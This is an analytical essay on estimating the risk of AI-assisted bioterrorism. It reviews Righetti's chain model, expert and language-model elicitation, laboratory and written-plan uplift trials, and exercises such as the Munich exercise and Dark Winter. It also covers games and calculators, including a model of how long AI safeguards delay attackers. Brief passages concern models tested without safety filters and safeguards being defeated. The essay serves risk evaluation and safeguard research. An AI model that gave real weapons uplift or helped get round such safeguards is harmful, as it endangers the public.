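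In the last column, the chance of an epidemic triples while expected deaths rise by only 40%. This apparent inconsistency can arise because each median is taken separately, so the medians for two questions may reflect different experts' answers. With six experts, one changed answer can also move a median a long way.

They disagreed more about single parameters, and some reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap. The median superforecaster's estimate of the radicalisation rate among science graduates was about three times Righetti's. Both groups thought "other" attackers were less likely to succeed at the operational stage than he did. Both also varied the chance of escalation with the attacker's training, whereas he used 20% for everyone.

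The reviewers' comments show how little evidence they had. Several thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, for example because they earn more, and two argued the opposite. One thought that cuts to American science funding might be radicalising scientists. Another declined to raise the radicalisation rate in the AI scenario because doing so was "too speculative", and two others made similar points. Righetti simply assumed that increase, which accounts for almost half of the added risk in his model. Another reviewer wrote of the whole exercise, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

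The agreement on the baseline is mildly reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the reviewers had read his argument and worked within his model. The larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute isn't fully independent of his work either, because he used its answers for several parameters and is one of its 13 authors.

### Who counts as an expert

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only, and 17% in laboratory biology only. They are well placed to judge how hard the laboratory work is, but it is less clear that they know how many people want to cause an epidemic, which is a question for specialists in terrorism. Those who attend workshops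 on AI and biosecurity may also be more worried about the danger than colleagues who don't.

Righetti's small panel was broader in this respect. It included Gary Ackerman, who founded a division on unconventional weapons at the terrorism research centre START, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether fears of biological attack are exaggerated.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown skill with evidence and probabilities. The institute selected them for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where questions are usually settled within months or a few years. But these tournaments can't easily test whether somebody can distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

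Estimates sometimes depend on which group of forecasters is asked. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that superforecasters and specialists gave substantially different risks of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of the world's population. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.04% for a genetically engineered pandemic between 2023 and 2030, and 0.06% between 2030 and 2050. The two groups' answers were much closer in the 2025 survey, at least on the effect of AI.

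A larger panel helps less than its size suggests when its members share the same sources and assumptions. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, six experts would provide as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and 46 would provide as much as 3.2. Adding people with a different background, who make different mistakes, would improve the estimate more than adding forty from the same workshops.

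### Language models as simulated experts

Murray and colleagues use language models because few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack, and because their method needs many estimates. An expert who made 50 estimates for each of nine scenarios would make 450 in total, and would have to start again when a new benchmark replaced an old one. A language model can do this in minutes, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat the exercise.

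They propose using such models only after comparing them with human experts. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, there were tenfold gaps between the models' estimates and the experts', so the results for the other eight scenarios might have been very different if human experts had made the estimates. The gaps don't show whose estimates were closer to the truth.

The errors of SaferAI's five simulated experts are likely to be strongly correlated, because the same training produced all five. If the correlation were 0.8, the five would provide only as much information as 1.2 independent experts. They may agree closely, and a simulation that treats their agreement as evidence will give a range that is too narrow. Using models from several developers would probably help, although these are also trained on much of the same text, which may include the published estimates that a modeller wants to check.

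Language models can also influence a value less visibly. To estimate perseverance, Righetti used an AI system to help judge how much effort past attackers' preparations represented, such as firearms training or raising money. The records of what the attackers did are real, but converting them into months of effort took judgement.

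## Checking the values against evidence

Righetti's model puts the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic at 0.15% today and about 1% with the AI system in his main scenario. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90.4% at the higher one, so ten quiet years would favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.09. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end the decade 52% confident in the lower one. It would take about 350 quiet years to favour the lower rate by a factor of 20, and the AI systems would be obsolete long before then.

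An epidemic would be stronger evidence. The chance of at least one in ten years is 1.5% on the lower figure and 9.6% on the higher, so an epidemic would favour the higher figure by a factor of 6.4. But officials want the estimate to help prevent an attack, so they can't wait for one to test it. Models of cybercrime are easier to check. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that cyberattacks provide a huge sample of successes and failures, while fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks are on record.

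Some of the model's parameters are easier to test than its final probability, because researchers can safely stage the step that a parameter describes.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct test so far concerns L, the share of people who would succeed at the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors.

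The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no experience of laboratory biology, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. Together the tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

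The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group did (6.6%), as did four in the AI group (5.2%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI access cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

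Righetti's scenario begins with a gain of ten percentage points. For these counts, a standard interval for the difference between two small percentages (Newcombe's method) runs from about −10 to +7 points. A ten-point gain therefore looks unlikely for mid-2025 models under the trial's conditions, but a smaller one is quite possible.

The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

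The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35).

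Multiplying L for science graduates and "others" in Righetti's model by that ratio, with nothing else changed, raises the hand-calculated chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.19% a year. The top of the ratio's interval gives 0.24%, compared with 1.4% in his AI scenario. People with PhDs account for most of the model's baseline risk, and the trial did not test them.

But the trial did not measure quite the same thing as L. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. This probably helps explain why even the internet group's 6.6% is far above the 1% that Righetti assumes for science graduates.

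The trial could also understate what AI can do for a determined person. Participants could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. One of the trial's researchers, giving personal views on the website of the evaluation organisation METR (2026), adds that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new AI model more useful. The researcher also stresses that the trial directly addressed only one danger, novices doing laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Measuring how much AI helps expert teams would require a different and harder study.

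### How well forecasters predicted the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were out.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
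| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

All three groups of forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. The samples are small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The ranking also depends on what counts as accuracy. A modeller who wants to know the effect of AI needs the ratio between the columns. The virologists' medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, the superforecasters' by 2 and the whole sample's by about 2.3. Since the combined analysis later gave 1.32, the virologists may have been badly wrong about novices and roughly right about AI. (Ratios of separate medians are only rough.)

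Accuracy in predicting the laboratory trial was only weakly related to views of the overall risk. Parry and colleagues asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%, and the middle half of the answers still varied by a factor of more than 70, from 0.01% to 0.725%.

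Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but the trial may not be the only reason, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

The survey also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The median forecaster would then put the yearly risk at 0.7%, roughly double. In Righetti's model, multiplying L by five for the two less expert groups has a similar effect, raising the hand-calculated chance from 0.17% to 0.38%. In both cases, a fivefold increase in laboratory success produces much less than a fivefold increase in risk. The match could be a coincidence, since the forecasters were also counting accidents and other kinds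 of attacker.

### Evidence from 2026

Four leading AI models came out while the trial was running, according to the researcher's post on METR's website. The researcher proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The other studies published in 2026 measured different things.

AI helps novices a great deal with work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology questions and programming problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The language models alone often scored higher than the people using them.

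Using 4.16 instead of 1.32 as the multiplier for L would raise the estimated yearly chance from 0.19% to 0.34%, but it would be a mistake because answering questions is not laboratory work. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results for each level of expertise.

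Results are more mixed for written attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing one. The model exceeded this threshold only for radiological plans, and biological plans improved least. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

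The strict standard guards against false alarms, but AI could fail it and still help somewhat. The scores are also experts' opinions of plans that nobody carried out, so a modeller who uses them is replacing one set of elicited values with another.

A smaller trial shows why the comparison group matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants planned how to reconstruct a virus. It tested whether the company's model, Beam, helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model offers material help. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help equally. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

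Other researchers reexamined the 2025 laboratory trial to learn why AI had helped so little. One of its tasks began at the computer, where participants had to choose suitable materials and a method. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But only 12 completed the task, which suggested that novices lacked the necessary manual skill.

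Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and chat records. Many participants had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The AI models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

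If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice the real number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice were likely more able than the rest. Still, a value of L measured with 2025 models is now more likely to be too low than too high.

AI companies have also changed their assessments. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A modeller can't turn "meaningfully" into a value for L, but the judgement is a reason to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Forecasters who saw the 2025 results have already predicted the outcome of a repeat, with a median for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

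### What became of older forecasts

Some forecasts of attacks are old enough to compare with events. Righetti mentions the 2005 Lugar survey, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Nobody carried out a mass killing with such weapons in that time. Whether there was any attack at all depends on the definition, because insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007.

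Even if no event had counted as an attack, the experts would not have been clearly wrong, since they gave that outcome a 50% chance. A rival forecast of a 5% chance of an attack would have made the outcome 1.9 times as likely. If the experts' rate had continued for twenty years, though, the chance of no attack would have been only 6%. A forecast that high can be discredited within a career, but 0.15% a year is too low for a career without attacks to count much against it.

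The problem is worse for forecasts about the end of the century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. According to Williams's write-up of the biological results with the institute, the median expert on biological risk put the chance that pathogens will cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.012%, which is 84 times lower. Both figures combine natural and engineered pathogens, but the two groups disagreed most about engineered ones. If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate, which makes survival 1.01 times as likely as the experts' estimate does.

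Only seven experts on biological risk answered the final survey. The institute recruited partly from people who study existential risk, so these experts may have been more worried than their colleagues. The groups also gave fairly similar answers to narrower questions about laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of the parts, or that the experts had other dangers in mind. A chain model can expose such a mismatch because its user sees the product of the separate answers.

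### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on numbers like these. Their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* is about human extinction caused by AI, but much of the argument applies to any unprecedented catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can derive a probability from the record of similar events, from a theory of how the event would happen, or from personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no comparable record and no adequate theory, which leaves only judgement. But nobody can measure how well a forecaster judges events this rare. Someone with an excellent record on elections could overstate tiny risks a hundredfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government which restricts what people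 may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this requirement.

The point about judgement holds for the final probability in a misuse model, as the ten-year calculation shows. The point about records is weaker for biological attacks than for extinction by AI. Degree statistics, past plots, natural epidemics and a laboratory trial each bear on part of the chain, and readers can examine how a published model uses them. But Righetti grades the public evidence as low for three of his parameters (laboratory success, radicalisation and escalation), so readers still mostly have to trust somebody's judgement on those.

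Kapoor also contributed to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The first, a classroom exercise with about a dozen students, did not compare chatbots with the internet. Two larger studies did, and found no statistically significant effect. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge its significance. Peppin and colleagues also noted that getting information is only an early step in an attack, and that no study had connected it to the later steps. They concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk.

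This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2024, but small studies without a significant effect can't show that no effect exists. Later results have also superseded part of the review's conclusion, at least for work at a computer. The review's main recommendation is to study the whole chain from intention to release, which is close to what a model like Righetti's is meant to cover. This recommendation supports collecting better inputs more than giving up on models.

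The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and would halve the yearly risk of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. On average, it pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 0.4%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no one there has named a figure.

This reply shows that refusing to state a number doesn't make a decision neutral, but the reply doesn't make anyone's number more reliable. Unreliable probabilities can still be good enough for deciding on cheap precautions, though not expensive ones. The middle half of the forecasters' answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, which is too wide a range to settle whether to buy the $2 billion safeguard. If the safeguard cost $20 million, it would pay for itself at any risk above 0.004%, and almost everyone in that range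 would agree to buy it.

A government could instead prepare for the worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend when nobody can estimate what an attacker knows. This requires no probabilities once the cases to consider have been listed, but deciding which cases are too far-fetched to list is still a judgement about how likely they are.

### Checking a parameter and validating a model

Even if a much larger trial measured L exactly, the model could still be wrong, because the other parameters might be wrong, the steps might be correlated, or attackers might switch to a route the model leaves out. To validate a model, researchers have to compare its results with events they did not use to build it.

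The final result of Righetti's model is too rare to check against evidence, but the model also implies that serious attempts should be much more common. Multiplying the number of people in each group by its radicalisation rate gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or 26 in a decade, nearly all of which fail. Police and intelligence agencies could compare that figure with the number of attempts they see.

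Such a count could also resolve which of Righetti's radicalisation rates is right, since the rate in his tables is thirty times the one in his appendix. For science graduates, the tables imply about six attempts in ten years and the appendix implies 0.2. If agencies could detect every attempt and found none by science graduates in a decade, that result would be about 330 times as likely under the appendix's rate as under the tables' rate. By comparison, ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.09 times as likely if the annual probability of an epidemic were 0.15% as it would be if the probability were 1%.

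Agencies miss some people who work alone, so a low count could mean few attempts or poor detection. They would have to estimate the share they miss before using the count.

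## Tabletop exercises, games and interactive calculators

Officials can use a risk model without reading its formula. In a tabletop exercise, the model's numbers are fixed and participants make decisions. In a game, the players' choices, and often dice rolls, change the numbers. With a web calculator, readers set the numbers themselves.

Each format would present the toy hazard, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, differently. In an exercise, a facilitator would announce that 100,000 people had died and ask ministers what to do next, so they would not have to consider the 1% probability. In a game, a team might spend part of its budget on a defence that halves an attacker's chance of success, and a die roll would determine whether the next attempt succeeded. In a calculator, a reader who thought there were fewer attackers could lower that number and see expected deaths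 fall.

### The 2025 Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, holds exercises on biological threats with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe the fifth, which took place in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed a fictional attack. An extremist group in the invented country of Ankovia poses as a biotechnology start-up, uses AI design tools to engineer a virus and releases it. The story has three "moves":

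| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Main topic of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus, AI design tools and the lack of safeguards on them |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The risks and benefits of these tools |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | How to prevent another attack |

The participants' discussion could not change these counts. Two modellers at the consulting firm Deloitte had produced them with the same general kind of epidemic model that Event 201 used.

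An appendix lists the model's inputs, some of which come from data. In outbreaks of a related natural virus, each infected person passed it to about 2.4 others, and experience with COVID-19 suggested that public-health measures would cut this by 40%. Severance and colleagues label other inputs "Scenario", meaning that they stipulated them. These include a 10% chance that an infection causes severe paralysis, certain death for paralysed patients who don't get a ventilator, and a vaccine that arrives after 400 days.

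The estimate of 60 million deaths depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of infections cause severe paralysis. In the appendix, the world has about 658,000 ventilators, and each patient needs one for 28 days. Over 400 days, those ventilators could treat at most 9.4 million of the roughly 86 million people with severe paralysis. The 10% rate is 200 to 400 times the rate at which polio causes respiratory failure. At polio's rate, the same 857 million infections would kill at most about 430,000 people, even with no ventilators.

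The arrival of the vaccine matters nearly as much, because the story ends there. If deaths grew at a steady pace between the second and third moves, they doubled about every 29 days, and a story that ended 100 days earlier would have had about 6 million deaths. (The appendix also says that its assumed 4 million vaccinations a day are close to the COVID-19 peak, which in fact exceeded 40 million. This error has no effect on the toll, since vaccination has only just begun when the story ends.)

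The model has no input for the chance of an attack or for how much AI raises that chance. The exercise supplies only one term of Righetti's formula, D, the deaths from a successful attack. Its value for D is six times the top of his 90% interval.

### What the participants concluded

Severance and colleagues report six findings: the scenario is plausible and deserves action soon; AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons; existing security arrangements are inadequate; the developers of biological AI tools should lead on safeguards; governments need an international forum; and rules should preserve AI's benefits.

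Several of these were already built into the scenario. The attackers succeeded with AI tools that had no safeguards, and AI then sped up work on a vaccine. In the third move, participants acted as a commission that had to recommend ways to prevent misuse. None favoured waiting to see how the risk developed, which is unsurprising given that 60 million people had just died in the scenario.

The participants themselves judged the scenario plausible, but their judgement is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. Several described it as the sort of event that worries security professionals despite its assumed low probability. The scenario also can't show that AI would enable novices to carry out such an attack, because the fictional group included trained microbiologists and virologists. Some participants argued that access to materials and hands-on skill would remain obstacles, whatever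 AI could explain.

The discussion was more informative about remedies. The organisers offered six kinds of measure, and the participants judged how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hinder science. They most favoured managed access, which would let only vetted users work with the most powerful design tools. Most wanted to reject controls on training data or explore them only in narrow cases, because so much biological data is already public. They disagreed sharply about punishments, and several warned that codes of conduct could become "security theater". None of these preferences followed from the scenario, although the choice of participants may have influenced them. For example, the group praised the DNA synthesis industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI developers, and two of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic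 DNA.

The report's four recommendations are its authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. In their web summary of *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran give the key takeaway as a "plausible near-term risk" that calls for action now, but the exercise had no way to estimate when an attack might happen.

### Dark Winter and the spread of smallpox

One disputed input can call a whole exercise into question, as happened with Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack on the United States in June 2001. According to *Dark Winter*, a web page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the organisers, former senior officials played the National Security Council in three meetings covering about two weeks of the crisis, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries. CIDRAP's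 *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports 16,000 cases, 1,000 deaths and a dwindling vaccine supply near the end of the exercise. The scenario's longer forecast was as many as 3 million infections and 1 million deaths, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*.

Scientific American also reports that the designers assumed each patient would infect ten others for several generations of spread. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third generation, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others and eight if each infects two. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) found a similar sensitivity to the transmission rate in a model with no public-health response. Ten initial infections grew to 214 cases after 90 days if each patient infected 1.5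 people, and to 4,478 if each infected three.

J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only once they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick. A critical Fox News article quotes CDC researchers who concluded that nobody could reliably demonstrate that patients infected more than two people on average.

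The organisers also had supporting evidence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the exercise's modelling inputs as fictional, but also cites European outbreaks in which patients had the potential to infect 10 to 20 others. In one such outbreak, in 1970, a man with an unusual cough infected 19 people at a German hospital, including one who had only walked briefly into the lobby.

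The disagreement was partly about which stage of an epidemic the rate describes. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001) reports an analysis in *Nature* by the British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach. They estimated that patients in the community would typically infect four to six others, but as many as 10 to 12 before the authorities recognised the disease. A rate of ten is therefore defensible for the first patients, but much harder to defend for later generations of cases, when hospitals would be looking for smallpox and health workers would be tracing contacts.

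In Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, an interviewee identified as "RL", apparently the exercise's co-designer Randy Larsen, remembers the rate as three. The figure of 10 to 20 on the organisers' page fits the higher number better. RL also calls the rate irrelevant, because the exercise was meant to test whether the country was prepared. That is fair for some findings, such as the confusion between federal and state authorities, but less convincing for the vaccine shortage, since a slower epidemic would have left fewer people to vaccinate. A later smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, used a ratio of "1-3", which Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* calls relatively conservative.

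Dark Winter reached people who made policy. A month afterwards, Nunn told a congressional hearing about it and said that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, referred to it several times, according to Scientific American. The same article says that the American plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, but it doesn't say how much Dark Winter influenced the plan. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 had also given officials a strong, separate reason to prepare, and these accounts don't show that the vaccination plan would have been different without the exercise.

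### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about states and companies competing to build very powerful AI, and players can change the course of events. Its subject is much broader than misuse, and it doesn't estimate the risk from someone like a lone attacker. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described an early version that they had tested at more than 30 events.

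Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, explain the later rules. There are usually four teams, two for governments such as the United States and China and two for technology companies. In each turn, every team does two things without knowing what the others have chosen:

- It picks up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a new law or a cyberattack.
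- It divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which sets out the advances that each new AI capability requires.

A facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, and these affect whether its actions succeed. Dice settle some uncertain outcomes. Teams have their own victory conditions, and some endings count as a loss for everyone.

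Three facilitators reviewed 43 games they had run between 2020 and 2024. In these games, companies usually raced one another, and stressed safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Governments that were falling behind sometimes used force to stop a rival from deploying its most advanced system. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

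That third is not an estimate of the probability of an invasion, because the outcomes depended on who was playing and on how facilitators judged improvised actions on the spot. Repeated games somewhat resemble the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, but a simulation draws its inputs from stated distributions. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The evidence on what happened is also patchy, because the facilitators had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

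There may have been few policymakers among the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the groups that arranged games, including AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies. The list has no category for governments, although three games fall under "other".

### Two web calculators

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built an interactive version of Righetti's bioterrorism model so that readers could try their own assumptions and see how the results change. The model takes 14 numbers: four for each of its three groups of people, plus the chance of escalation and the death toll. Changing these numbers doesn't change the formula, so the model still covers only lone attackers, gives them a single route and applies one chance of escalation to all three groups.

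Few readers will have an opinion on all 14 numbers, and it is easiest to accept Righetti's values for the rest. Suppose a reader thinks the figures for laboratory success, operational success, radicalisation and escalation are all twice as high as they should be. Correcting only the first lowers the hand-calculated baseline from 0.17% a year to 0.09%, while correcting all four lowers it to 0.01%. A reader who adjusts only the parameter she knows best may therefore get an answer that still mostly reflects Righetti's judgement. People also tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and this may have affected Righetti's eleven reviewers too.

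The second calculator accompanies the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this model as the link between safeguard tests and risk estimates. The model's inputs are experts' estimates about attackers and the damage they would do, plus the delay the company measures in its own tests.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions built into the model and say openly that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious:

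1. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
5. Attackers ask a safeguarded assistant for the same help, in the same order, as they would ask one without safeguards.
6. They need a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing much from more.

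The second assumption conflicts with Righetti's main scenario, in which people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. If he had kept the number of attempts per person fixed as well, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the hand-calculated yearly chance of an epidemic, instead of 1.2. A user could therefore enter the same beliefs about an AI system's abilities into both models and get quite different answers, because the models treat the number of attempts differently.

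Example values can also end up supporting a decision. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a method that defeated all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, and they concluded that a company with one month to respond would have enough time. This follows from those settings, but a month might be too long if attackers worked faster or the threshold were lower. They call the simulation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and urge caution wherever a safety argument depends on its details.

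The paper's equations also contain an error that would carry over into any calculator rebuilt from them. The formula for risk without the AI assistant uses the success rates of people who have the assistant with no safeguards. In the earlier example of 100 attackers a year, a one-month delay left 5.6 successes, compared with 2.8 without AI and 14 with unprotected AI. Correctly subtracting the 2.8 gives 2.8 added successes, but the printed formula subtracts the 14 and gives −8.4, which would mean that releasing the assistant reduced the risk.

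### Evidence on what participants learn

Researchers have to ask participants the same questions before and after an exercise to find out whether it taught them anything. The Munich report records what participants said during the exercise but not what they believed beforehand, so a participant who called the attack plausible may already have thought so.

The published evidence on Intelligence Rising is also thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game can change players' minds considerably. They say it makes very large changes from AI seem possible, teaches humility about strategic plans and draws attention to cybersecurity. They note that they base this on facilitators' impressions from conversations during and just after games. In 2024, a separate team was preparing a more rigorous study with surveys and interviews.

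*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a basic test of a party game on a related subject, how generative AI behaves. Thirty adults completed a survey, played six seven-minute rounds and then completed a second survey immediately afterwards, when the lesson was freshest. Everyone played, so the researchers couldn't compare the game with an alternative such as an hour's reading on the subject. The players weren't officials, and the game didn't cover catastrophic risk.

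By contrast, the forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial gave answers before and after learning them, which shows how far their views of the risk moved. But even a measured change in belief isn't necessarily an improvement. A minister who leaves an exercise twice as worried has a more accurate view of the risk only if she was not worried enough before.

### Engagement and the designers' lesson

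Advocates of exercises and games usually argue that they hold people's attention. Players of Intelligence Rising were more engaged and more inventive in person than online, where some turned to answering emails. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, and few officials would spend that long on a technical report. Having to act also exposes gaps that a reader might miss. In Dark Winter, the players had to decide who controlled quarantine and what to tell the press while the vaccine ran out.

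Critics can object that the designers choose what players learn, and the designers partly agree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who also created the game push its stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". The designers deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to, so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than players had expected. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to help the Trump administration "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination or cooperation".

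Sponsors can also favour particular lessons. After the Munich exercise, NTI recommended more international support for forums on AI and biology, and gave as an example one that it had set up. *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (FP Analytics, 2024) describes a game at the same conference a year earlier, in which 24 leaders played governments and international bodies in another fictional pandemic with an AI-engineered virus. One partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, campaigns for the ability to produce vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. The game's proposals included a 100-day timeline for vaccines.

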